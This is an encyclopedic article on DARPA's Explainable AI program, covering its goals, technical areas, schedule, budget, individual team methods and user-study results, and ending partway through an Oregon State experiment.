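# DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program: structure, technical areas and challenge problems

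## Why DARPA started the program, and how it divided the work and the time

From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). Eleven teams built machine-learning systems (systems that derive their rules from data) that could give users reasons for their outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) evaluated the results. DARPA dates from 1958 and is part of the Department of Defense. Its job is to advance technologies that keep the US military ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) lists stealth, precision-guided missiles and the internet among the results of research DARPA funded.

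### The problem as DARPA put it in 2016

DARPA began planning the program in 2015. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had broken through in image recognition in 2012, and three years later people wanted to know how to manage systems that looked inscrutable. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), written by the program's managers and its lead evaluator, describes a year of surveying researchers and weighing strategies before DARPA called for proposals on 10 August 2016.

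In that solicitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency attributed the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned by logical inference over symbols that a person could more or less read. They could produce a trace of their inference steps, which researchers used to build explanations. But these programs cost too much to build and broke down on real-world problems. The methods that overtook them worked better but were harder to explain. These methods learn a model of the world and hold it in their own internal form. DARPA's examples included random forests, deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

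Gunning and Aha conceded in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the early systems' explanations had also fallen short of what users needed, since a summary of a system's inner workings may not explain much to the person using it. This helps make sense of DARPA's decision to fund interface design and psychology as well as new learning methods.

DARPA also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, especially deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which a person can follow branch by branch, tended to be less accurate. David Gunning, the program manager, briefed prospective bidders the day after the solicitation came out. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted some fifteen methods on a chart of accuracy against explainability, and labelled the explainability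 "notional". Nobody had an agreed way to measure explainability, so the program started from an illustration of the trade-off rather than data about it. DARPA wanted a range of techniques, rather than one method that would eliminate the trade-off, so that later developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for how much explanation.

The teams were to create learning techniques that produce explainable models, meaning models whose reasons a system can convey to a person. These models, combined with good ways of presenting the reasons, were meant to let end users understand, manage and "appropriately trust" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so an explanation that only makes people more trusting could count as a failure.

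DARPA used "end user" to mean the person who depends on a system's output, and it gave two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large data sets, and needs to know why the algorithm picked out some activity for further investigation. A test operator tests a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on future missions, which requires some understanding of why it acts as it does. Gunning expressed these users' needs as questions to the machine, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

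Neither example involves an engineer debugging a model, but DARPA did not always leave developers out. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), a budget paper for applied research in computing, listed developers and senior leaders along with users as people who must feel confident enough to deploy AI. By July 2021, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* showed developers, end users and policymakers as separate audiences, each with its own use for explanations.

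### Two technical areas and an evaluator

DARPA split the problem into three research challenges: how to produce more explainable models, how to design the explanation interface, and what people need psychologically from an explanation. The explanation interface is the part of a system that presents explanations and lets the user explore them. DARPA divided the contracts into two technical areas. Technical Area 1 (TA1), explainable learners, covered both the models and the interfaces, and Technical Area 2 (TA2) covered the psychology.

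An explainable learner is a prototype that combines an explainable model with an explanation interface, and every TA1 team had to build both. DARPA argued that breakthroughs were more likely to come from the right combination of machine learning and human-computer interaction, so Gunning told bidders that each team should include a lead investigator or group from each field. The rule seems meant to prevent teams from building a model that only its makers can understand, or an attractive interface for a model that explains little. Interface designers were also expected to consider the user's mental model, meaning the user's understanding of how the system works and what it will do.

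DARPA was not interested in funding research on user modelling or personalization for its own sake, though a good explanation dialogue might well involve either. It also ruled out work that would mainly bring evolutionary improvements to existing practice.

Gunning expected TA2 to go to a single team, probably from a university, doing mostly theoretical work. It would summarize what psychologists know about explanation, build a computational model from it, and advise both the TA1 teams and the evaluator. DARPA chose the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). No proposal could cover both technical areas, although an organization could submit a separate proposal for each and might win both.

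The government would fill the role of evaluator without taking bids. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), an update from that November, named NRL as the evaluator. Under the 2016 plan, the evaluator would spend Phase 1 working out test problems and measures with the teams. In Phase 2 it would supply the test data, problem definitions and human subjects, and analyze the results. It would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline for the new systems. The evaluation depended on user studies, in which people work with a system, with or without explanations, while researchers measure their answers and performance.

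The teams and the evaluator were to work on two challenge problem areas, data analytics and autonomy, which match the two example users. In data analytics, a system classifies events of interest in mixed-media data for an analyst. In autonomy, a system learns a policy, the rule for choosing its next action, for simulated missions under an operator.

Accounts of the program differ on how many technical areas it had. The solicitation lists two, which cover only the work that outsiders could bid for. The later retrospective by Gunning and colleagues counts all the work and so adds evaluation as a third area, as does the website of XAITK, the software toolkit that came out of the program. The division of labor itself did not change. One argument for counting evaluation is that DARPA had called the measurement of explanations "a research challenge in its own right".

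### The timetable, planned and actual

Bidders had less than three months to prepare full proposals, which were due on 1 November 2016, with abstracts due on 1 September. The work had a nominal start date of 1 May 2017 and was to last four years.

DARPA divided the four years into two phases. Phase 1, "Technology Demonstrations", would last 18 months, and in it each TA1 team would work on test problems of its own choosing. Phase 2, "Comparative Evaluations", would last 30 months and put the teams onto common problems, shared tests that the evaluator would set so that DARPA could compare the systems with one another. The order was sensible. In 2016 nobody knew which approaches would win funding, so DARPA left the number and nature of the common problems open until it had picked the teams. (It later dropped the common problems altogether.)

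The plan had three evaluations, one late in Phase 1 and two a year apart in Phase 2. It also had six program reviews, three in the first year and one in each year after that.

| Step | Plan of August 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kickoff review | May 2017 | 9–11 May 2017 |
| Progress review, with first demonstrations | Month 6 | 6–8 November 2017 |
| Review with technology demonstrations | Month 12 | May 2018 |
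| First evaluation | Months 14–16 | Autumn 2018 |
| Second and third evaluations | Phase 2, a year apart | Both took place in Phase 2 |
| End of program | Spring 2021 | 2021 |

Each team had to send DARPA a technical report within ten days of the end of every month, annotated slides within two weeks of every review, and a final technical report. Teams with cost-reimbursement contracts or agreements also had to report their spending monthly. Every team had to expect a site visit at least once a year. At the end of Phase 2, the TA1 teams were to hand over software libraries and toolkits, with the source code.

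The early reviews ran on time, but the first evaluation was late. At the May 2018 review, the teams showed initial versions of their systems and results from pilot studies. The evaluation was planned for months 14 to 16, which ran from about July to September 2018 if month 6 was November 2017 and month 12 was May 2018. The program's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives November 2018 as the date of the full Phase 1 evaluations. Gunning and Aha confirm that they took place in the fall, and that the teams presented their results at a program meeting in the winter of 2019. Turek cites a written report on the evaluations dated 16 May 2019.

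A delay of two or three months did little harm, because the 2016 schedule had left the analysis of the first evaluation to Phase 2. More tellingly, the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 renamed Phase 2 "Government Evaluations", dropping the word "comparative".

### Teams, money and managers

Gunning told bidders in 2016 to expect eight to twelve TA1 teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven. Universities led seven of them: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers. Charles River Analytics, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four. At Gunning's rates, eleven teams would cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year, not counting the psychology team or the evaluation.

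DARPA's budget papers give a rough check on that range. Each contains a request for the coming fiscal year and revised figures for the two years before it. Fiscal 2017 ended in September, so it covered only the first five months of the program. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from the 2017 paper already mentioned, the February 2018 paper, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019).

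| Fiscal year | Paper of May 2017 | Paper of February 2018 | Paper of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.000 | 11.090 | – |
| 2018 | 23.840 (request) | 18.446 | 17.446 |
| 2019 | – | 22.000 (request) | 18.830 |
| 2020 | – | – | 26.050 (request) |

The revised figures for 2018 and 2019 are well within the range. Divided among eleven teams, they come to about $1.6 million and $1.7 million per team, though the true averages were presumably lower, since the same budget line probably had to cover other costs. The latest figures for fiscal 2017 to 2020 add up to about $73 million. That total assumes the 2020 request was granted in full, and it leaves out the program's last months, in fiscal 2021.

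Two of the requests exceed the $22 million ceiling. The 2018 request, in the May 2017 paper, also covered work on robust control of autonomous systems, commonsense reasoning about the physical world and human-computer teams. In the February 2018 paper, DARPA removed those topics from the XAI entry and lowered the 2018 figure by $5.4 million. The same paper introduced a program called Assured Autonomy, described it as "an outgrowth" of XAI and gave it $14.7 million for 2018. The total for the budget project that contained both programs stayed at $82.108 million. DARPA does not explain the connection, but XAI appears to have lost its side topics and some of its money with them. DARPA attributed the increase it wanted in 2020 to continued development, faster integration of the new techniques into working systems and more testing.

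The Pentagon funded the program from its applied research category, which lies between basic research and the development of technology for field trials. This suited the program, which produced prototypes and experiments with users rather than equipment for the field.

The program was previously called Understanding Machine Intelligence, according to the 2017 budget paper. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over alternatives such as "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and because the word reflected the program's interest in the psychology of explaining.

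Gunning created XAI and managed it until 2019, about its midpoint. He had earlier led the DARPA program that produced the technology behind Apple's Siri. His successor, Matt Turek, joined DARPA in July 2018. Turek had previously led a computer vision team at Kitware, a partner in Berkeley's XAI team. Gunning was in charge during the first evaluation, and Turek ran most of Phase 2.

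## What the explainable learner teams had to build

A TA1 proposal had to cover five topics, and DARPA graded the answers as part of its scientific and technical merit.

Each team first chose data analytics, autonomy or both as its problem area, and was to keep that choice through both phases. For its Phase 1 test problem, it had to specify the data or simulator, the function the system would learn, the kinds of explanation the system would give, and the decisions a user would make using those explanations.

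For the explainable model, bidders described the learning method, the training data and human effort it needed, and how they would measure its performance and explainability. For the interface, they supplied initial design ideas and sample explanations, and described the range of models it could handle. DARPA expected the design to change once users had tried it. The development sequence set out what the system would be able to do in each phase. The test plan covered how the team would evaluate its own work in Phase 1 and any data or equipment it needed from the government.

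DARPA also wanted the interface to include a dialog in which the user could "drill down into the explanation", for example by asking for the evidence behind a one-line reason and then for more detail. It also suggested explaining by example or analogy, and using pictures and natural language. As a starting point, DARPA cited a 2015 interface by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who had set out principles, built a prototype based on them and tested it with users. Their system explained a naive Bayes text classifier, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning model. The XAI teams were to do the same for far more complex models.

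The dialog helps explain why DARPA wanted machine-learning and human-computer-interaction researchers on one team. Users can drill down only as far as the model's reasons are intelligible, so interface designers need a say in how the model represents them. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues judged, while discussing how tricky user studies are to design, that teams with mixed expertise had been the most effective.

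### Three strategies

DARPA described three ways to get an explainable model. Teams could combine them or propose something completely different.

**Deep explanation** changes deep learning so that a network learns features people can understand or learns to produce explanations. Designers can alter the training data, the layers or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). They can also train a second network to write explanations, much as networks write image captions. In an example from DARPA's 2017 slides, the system identifies a Downy Woodpecker and cites its black and white plumage and the red on its crown. However, the second network may learn to write sentences that fit the picture but have little to do with how the first network reached its answer.

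**Interpretable models** are designed with a structure that a person can follow. Examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules learned from data, and models of cause and effect. DARPA wanted to fund such methods "even if their performance is less than optimal".

**Model induction** leaves the original model unchanged and treats it as a black box. Software feeds it inputs, observes the outputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a linear model around a single input, and the weights show which features mattered. The approach works on almost any system. DARPA also imagined richer versions that would "rationalize" plausible explanations. This was an odd goal for a program about appropriate trust, because a plausible explanation can be false.

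### Raytheon BBN: naming the neurons

Raytheon BBN's team built EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), an example of deep explanation that answers questions about images. A neuron in a deep network is a unit whose activity rises when the input contains certain patterns. In image networks, some of these patterns are things people have words for, such as wheels or handlebars, and the team labeled neurons with those words. When the network classifies a picture, the software traces the most active path to the answer and turns the labels along it into a sentence. Gunning and Aha give the result as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

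The explanation depends on how accurate and complete the neuron labels are. A neuron labelled "wheels" might also respond to dinner plates, and a neuron without a label cannot appear in the explanation, however much it contributed.

EQUAS had four modes of explanation, which DARPA's slides connect to argument and teaching:

- **Analytic statements** describe in words the elements that support a choice, as in the bicycle sentence.
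- **Visualizations** highlight the parts of the raw data that support it, such as a heat map over the wheels.
- **Cases** are similar examples or stories, such as other bicycles from the training data.
- **Rejections of alternatives** argue against other answers. For the bicycle, one might point out that a motorcycle would have an engine.

Users could examine the evidence under each mode in more detail. But *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), the team's account of the whole project, reported that static explanations had only limited benefits. The clearest success came from a form of rejection that taught people to tell similar birds apart. It showed them which small region of one picture, swapped into another, would push the classifier towards the other species. People trained this way identified 78.77% of new birds correctly, against 74.29%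 with ordinary heat maps and 71.09% with no explanation. These scores measure what people learned about birds rather than about the system.

The team did measure people's understanding of the system in another experiment. It wrote four rules of thumb by hand, including one that the system almost always fails when it has to read text. When people could see the rules, their accuracy at predicting whether the system would answer correctly rose from 61.4% to 63.9%.

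Ferguson and his team concluded that users should be able to edit an explanation and have the system change its behavior to match. Early results were mixed. When people chose among five routes proposed by a navigation system, its score for following instructions rose from 60.2% to 69.0%. When people adjusted an image classifier by picking one of five features to count against a match, they chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Their wrong choices did enough harm that the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.006 on average.

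### UT Dallas: probabilities that a computer can work out exactly

UT Dallas took the interpretable approach, using tractable probabilistic logic models. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of facts, so software can answer a question by computing how likely the answer is, given what it has observed. In many such models, the exact calculation becomes too slow to be practical as the number of facts grows, and the software has to approximate. Tractable models have a structure that keeps the exact calculation fast, which helps with explanation because the same calculation can produce both the answer and the reasons for it.

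The team used a cutset network, whose upper part resembles a decision tree. Each node splits on one variable, such as whether the picture contains a knife, and each branch carries a probability. Every path ends in a small network covering the remaining variables. To find the probability of a complete description of the scene, the software multiplies the probabilities along one path by the probability from the small network at its end.

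*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works on cooking videos. A 22-layer neural network labels each frame, using 28 possible labels for actions, objects and locations. The cutset network treats those labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and computes what is probably in the frame. A version that covers sequences of frames also accounts for how rarely activities change from one frame to the next.

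A user can ask, for example, whether the person in a video sliced an orange on the counter. The system answers yes or no and shows the relevant part of the video, the three most likely combinations of action, object and location, and its confidence in each item. The user might then notice that the system recognizes oranges only when a knife and a cutting board are also in view.

These explanations go back only as far as the labels, and do not cover why the neural network found an orange in the pixels. The team deliberately left that question out of its goals. The system is therefore only partly interpretable, because the neural network remains a black box.

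The team planned for users to explore and correct the model, suggest other explanations and add background knowledge. One of its three prototypes was a visual debugging tool that helps users identify what needs correcting by looking for errors in single videos and for patterns of error across many.

In the user studies, explanations made people faster, more accurate and more trusting on easy yes-or-no questions when the model was accurate. On a harder task, checking whether a set of videos complied with given policies, the benefits were inconsistent, and early impressions of the system could distort users' trust with or without explanations. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* that people who saw inaccurate explanations did worse than people who saw none.

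### Rutgers: choosing examples for a learner

Rutgers used Bayesian teaching, which treats explanation as a teacher's problem: which few examples would best lead a learner to the model's conclusion? If a classifier labels a face "angry", the user sees some faces that it resembles and some that it does not. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, state the rule as follows:

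$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x' \in \Omega} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}$$

Here Θ is the conclusion the user should reach, and x is a possible explanation, such as a set of faces. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a learner who sees x will reach Θ. P(x) is a prior preference among explanations, which can favor simple ones. Ω is the pool of candidate explanations, and dividing by the sum over Ω makes the probabilities add up to one. P_T(x | Θ) is the resulting probability that the teacher selects x.

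Suppose there are three candidate sets of faces, and the designer prefers small sets. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate set | Chance that the learner concludes "angry" | Prior preference | Product | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ten faces | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| B, three faces | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| C, five faces | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.47, so B's chance is 0.25 / 0.47, or 0.53. With no preference for small sets, A would have the highest chance. A system that outputs only the best explanation can pick the one with the largest product and skip the division.

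The difficult part is P_L, the model of the learner. In one application, the explanation was three training images per category, and the learner was a statistical classifier trained on just those images. The method looked for images that would bring this classifier close to the one trained on all the data. Whether those images also help a person depends on how similarly people and the classifier generalize. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bad learner model produces confusing explanations, and they recommend testing the learner model separately with users. Gunning and Aha report that, in early results, the examples helped people reason more accurately about how a model handles unfamiliar images and judge when to trust it on familiar ones.

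The formula also assumes a passive learner who cannot ask questions, which is hard to reconcile with DARPA's drill-down dialog. Rutgers worked on dialog separately, through an interface that guided users in exploring a model's parts. DARPA classed the team under model induction, although its explanations were small sets of examples rather than models in the usual sense.

### The eleven approaches

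The table condenses the descriptions that Gunning and Aha gave of all eleven teams.

| Lead institution | Model approach | Interface approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks with explicit modules, or extra networks trained to explain | Explanations taken directly from the model, or chosen by reasoning about the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal model learned by experimenting on a trained system | Interactive narratives |
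| UCLA | Graphs of how scenes and tasks fit together in space, time and cause | Explanations by composition, cause and utility |
| Oregon State | Programs whose open choices deep reinforcement learning fills in | Visual and verbal explanations for test pilots |
| PARC | Deep networks linked to a model of human cognition | Interactive displays, and a module for training the system |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Interactive explanations of changing systems |
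| SRI International | Deep networks with attention mechanisms, and generative networks | "Show-and-tell": visual evidence with written justifications |
| Raytheon BBN | Deep networks with neurons matched to concepts | Four modes based on argument and teaching |
| UT Dallas | Tractable probabilistic logic models | Tools to explore and correct the model |
| Texas A&M | Mimic learning, in which simple models imitate deep ones | Interactive heat maps and topic clusters |
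| Rutgers | Bayesian teaching | Selected examples and guided exploration |

Deep learning dominates the list, even among teams that set out to make it readable by other means.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA assumed a trade-off between performance and explainability. Its solicitation said only that the best-performing methods were "often" the least explainable, but the notional chart in its briefing slides makes the trade-off look more like a finding.

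In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote that the chart "exemplifies a blind belief in the myth" of a trade-off. She objected that it came from no data, that its axes had no units, and that it was unclear which algorithms would be compared to produce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, she argued, would hardly be fair. She credited the chart to the solicitation, but it is not among that document's six figures and comes from slides shown a day later. This error does not affect her argument. DARPA had labeled the chart "notional", so it was not claiming to have data, but it was still using the chart in 2017, and Gunning and Aha printed a version in 2019.

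Rudin argues that people working with data inspect a model's results, repair the data and try again, and that a readable model makes the repairs easier. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data produced much larger gains. She also notes that a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted whether defendants would reoffend as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

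These examples involve structured data (tables of meaningful variables). Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Much of the XAI program dealt with images, video and simulated missions, so her best evidence comes from outside its main focus.

Recent work on tabular data mostly supports her, though interpretable models sometimes perform slightly worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were a little less accurate, and another on public policy, which found no direct trade-off. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on AUC,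 which measures how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched all the black-box baselines on two data sets.

Rudin's other objection is a more serious problem for the program. An explanation that only approximates a black box must be wrong somewhere, or it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations belong to the other 10%. This objection applies directly to model induction, and the UT Dallas finding about inaccurate explanations shows that the harm occurs in practice. It does not apply to interpretable models such as Bayesian rule lists, DARPA's own example, which came from a paper that Rudin co-wrote.

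By 2021 the program's managers had softened their view. Gunning and colleagues wrote that they had found evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to explain gives it extra guidance about what matters. They added that this may not always hold, and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

The EQUAS team collected maps of the image regions people considered important for a question, and trained a network to rely on the same regions. On a test designed to catch systems that guess from the wording of the question, the network's accuracy was 46.73%, compared with 41.17% for earlier methods built on the same architecture. Ferguson and colleagues point out that their method had extra human input, in the form of maps for 6% of the training images. In another experiment, weighing explanations for competing answers raised one question-answering system's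 accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, but a stronger system's by only 1.2.

Human explanations can be useful training data, at least for weaker systems. Higher accuracy does not show whether the resulting network is easier for a user to understand. DARPA was right to fund a range of methods, but it had no good grounds for presenting the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a general pattern.

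### The software and the XAI Toolkit

Each team had to deliver source code, runnable object code, and documentation good enough to maintain the software. DARPA encouraged teams to deliver programs that did not depend on anything they had withheld. It asked for at least "Government Purpose Rights", which let the government use the software for its own purposes, and strongly encouraged open-source terms. The larger goal was a "plug-and-play" architecture in which developers could swap one team's components for another's.

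The public result is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Kitware, a company on Berkeley's team, says it built the first version in a one-year follow-on effort. XAITK combines a searchable repository of separate contributions, each under its own license, with a more integrated software framework. The repository is not plug-and-play. For example, the UT Dallas entry, *Explainable Video Activity Recognition Demo*, works only with pre-defined questions and videos.

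The framework includes xaitk-saliency, a package for making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. It handles image classification, object detection and reinforcement learning, among other tasks. XAITK offers it to data scientists and developers, whereas DARPA designed the program around analysts and operators. Rudin singled out saliency maps for criticism. In her example, the map of evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

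In November 2024, Kitware announced a $2.2 million contract from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to continue work on the XAITK toolkit and a companion toolkit for testing how computer vision models cope with degraded images (Kitware, 2024). Kitware's page about the office's program, *CDAO JATIC*, describes XAITK as a platform for saliency algorithms, so the continuing work seems to center on the saliency package rather than on the eleven teams' separate contributions.

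## The two challenge problem areas: data analytics and autonomy

DARPA chose data analytics and autonomy as its two problem areas because each combined a major type of machine learning with a military need. Data analytics paired classification with intelligence analysis, and autonomy paired reinforcement learning with managing drones and other autonomous systems.

### The analyst and the operator

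In data analytics, a classifier searches a large collection of video, images and structured records and flags items that might interest an intelligence analyst. In DARPA's briefing slides, it picks out "two trucks performing a loading activity". The system explains each recommendation, and the analyst then decides whether to investigate further, use the item as evidence in a report, or dismiss it as a false alarm.

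Besides false alarms, DARPA named two other problems for analysts. A classifier can drift, becoming less reliable as new data stop resembling its training data, and the analyst has to notice. Even a correct recommendation takes time to assess, because the analyst must work out whether it supports or contradicts a hypothesis. DARPA wanted test problems that called for explanations beyond what was obvious from the video alone. For example, if a video showed people loading two trucks, an explanation that linked the trucks to a shipping record would tell the analyst more than one that only described the loading.

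In autonomy, a simulated vehicle learns a policy for carrying out missions. After a mission, the user, who is an operator or test pilot, gets an explanation in an after-action review (a military debriefing about what happened and why) and then decides which tasks to trust the vehicle with next. DARPA expected conditions in the field to differ from the design specifications and people to want these systems for missions that nobody had planned for.

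The operator's problem is harder because an operator uses explanations to judge future missions, whereas an analyst uses each one to judge the item it came with. A perfect explanation of one maneuver is of little use unless the operator can also learn something from it about the next flight.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a vehicle low-level motor control, such as how to adjust its rotors in a gust of wind. DARPA wanted explanations of decisions that matter to operators and the missions they manage, not of motor control. For example, an operator who learns that a drone picks risky routes through valleys can keep it out of valleys, but can do little with an explanation of its rotor speeds.

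DARPA expected explanations to cover both the learned policy and any planning modules that worked alongside it. A drone might turn back because of its policy or because a separate route planner found no safe path. The operator would see the same turn in both cases, so explaining only the policy would leave out some of the most important decisions.

### What the teams worked on

Five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both. The table shows the Phase 1 test problems that Gunning and Aha listed, some of which the teams were still working towards.

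| Team | Data analytics | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Visual question answering, activity recognition, overhead images | Driving, StarCraft II |
| Charles River Analytics | Pedestrian detection, activity recognition | Atari games, StarCraft II |
| UCLA | Events filmed by a network of cameras | Robot doing daily tasks in virtual reality, driving in a game engine |
| Oregon State | – | Custom strategy game, StarCraft II |
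| PARC | – | Drone flights in the ArduPilot simulator |
| Carnegie Mellon | – | OpenAI Gym tasks, electrical grid, service robots, educational software |
| SRI International | Visual question answering, questions about movies | – |
| Raytheon BBN | Visual question answering on images and video | – |
| UT Dallas | Activities in laboratory and cooking videos | – |
| Texas A&M | Posts from Twitter and Facebook, news, images | – |
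| Rutgers | Images, text, visual question answering, movie events | – |

Four of the eight analytics teams used visual question answering, in which a system answers a person's question about a picture, such as "What is the man doing?" The task suits research on explanation because people can judge the answers without special training, but it leaves out the analyst's main job of sorting through a long list of recommendations. The news and social media posts that Texas A&M used were closer to the mixed material DARPA had described.

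The autonomy teams moved away from drones. DARPA had illustrated the problem area with the ArduPilot simulator, which runs open-source autopilot software on a simulated aircraft. In DARPA's slides of November 2017, both Berkeley and PARC planned to use the simulator, but by 2019 Berkeley had switched to driving and StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players build an economy and command armies in real time. That left PARC, which planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system. Strategy games resemble missions in one respect, since both require long chains of decisions against an opponent.

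### SRI: predicting when a system will be wrong

An analyst who can tell when a classifier is likely to be wrong can catch more false alarms. SRI and its partners at UC San Diego tested a version of this skill in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020). They asked 90 people to predict whether a system would answer questions about pictures correctly.

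In each trial, participants saw a picture and a question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and rated their own confidence. They then saw the correct answer and the system's five most likely answers. The researchers left out yes-or-no and counting questions to focus on questions with less obvious answers. Participants had one hour to complete as many trials as possible.

The participants formed six groups of 15. A control group never saw explanations. The other groups saw one of the following before making their predictions:

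- a heat map of the areas the system had focused on
- the same heat map, which participants could then redraw to make the system answer again
- the objects most relevant to the answer, with a diagram of how they were related and a short text
- highlighted outlines of whole objects
- all of these kinds of explanation together

These groups alternated between five trials with explanations and five without, so that the researchers could check whether people had learned anything that lasted.

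All five groups predicted more accurately than the control group. The improvement was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). This is more useful to an analyst than the reverse would be, because the explanations helped people spot errors. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the chi-squared test assumes that trials are independent and these 10,513 trials came from only 90 people.

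The participants' ratings are more worrying. People who rated an explanation as helpful tended to predict better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. On average, explanations helped people notice errors, but the ones people liked best could make errors harder to notice. A program that relied on satisfaction ratings could therefore choose explanations that encourage misplaced trust.

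Redrawing the heat map raised a similar problem, because people who could do it were more confident but less accurate than the other groups that saw explanations. Alipour and colleagues took the added confidence as a sign that interaction builds trust, but by DARPA's standard of appropriate trust, confidence that rises without accuracy is a fault.

People who saw every kind of explanation did no better than the other groups, and some said afterwards that there was too much to take in or that the explanations contradicted one another. They also completed only about 56 trials each in their hour, compared with about 275 in the control group. Some of that time went on rating the explanations, but reading them takes time too, and an analyst with a long queue would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the time.

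Some of the explanations would also be hard to provide in practice. The object labels, diagrams and texts relied on descriptions that people had already written for the pictures, which new surveillance footage would not have. The object outlines could still help people guess when the system would fail, but they were weak evidence of how it had reached its answer because they came from a different image-processing network.

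In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (2020), Alipour, Ray and colleagues from the same group also tested whether people could learn a system's general strengths and weaknesses. They showed participants 100 questions in blocks of four, with one question each about actions, attributes, objects and counting. After each block, participants ranked the four types by how well the system had handled them. The researchers then compared these rankings with the system's actual accuracy. The system's newer model, for example, was right on 88% of action questions but only 60% of counting questions.

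With that newer model, heat maps raised the final correlation between people's rankings and the real ones from 0.611 to 0.921. With an older model, the correlation rose only from 0.757 to 0.805, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.07). Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, heat maps helped much more with one model than with the other, so it is risky to recommend them in general based on a single system.

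### Oregon State: from explanations to a way of using them

Oregon State started with a similar question about an agent, a program that chooses its own actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people with no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank sits in the middle of four quadrants and has to attack something in one of them. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. A commercial game would have offered so many possible moves that participants might each have focused on different things.

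The agent learned to estimate the future reward from each possible attack, divided into six types such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

In situation s, Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects from action a, and Q(s, a) is the total across all types. The agent picks the action with the highest total. One kind of explanation showed each Q_c as a bar. In an invented example, attacking one fort has bars of +110 for harm to enemies and −40 for harm to allies, while attacking another has +50 and −5. The totals are 70 and 45, so the agent attacks the first fort, and the bars show that it accepts more harm to its allies in return for a larger reward from harming enemies.

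The other explanation was a set of saliency maps, which showed how much each object affected the estimates. The software made them by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and measuring how much the estimates changed. One group of participants saw the bars, another the maps, a third both and a fourth neither.

For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions, which is also true for an operator. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

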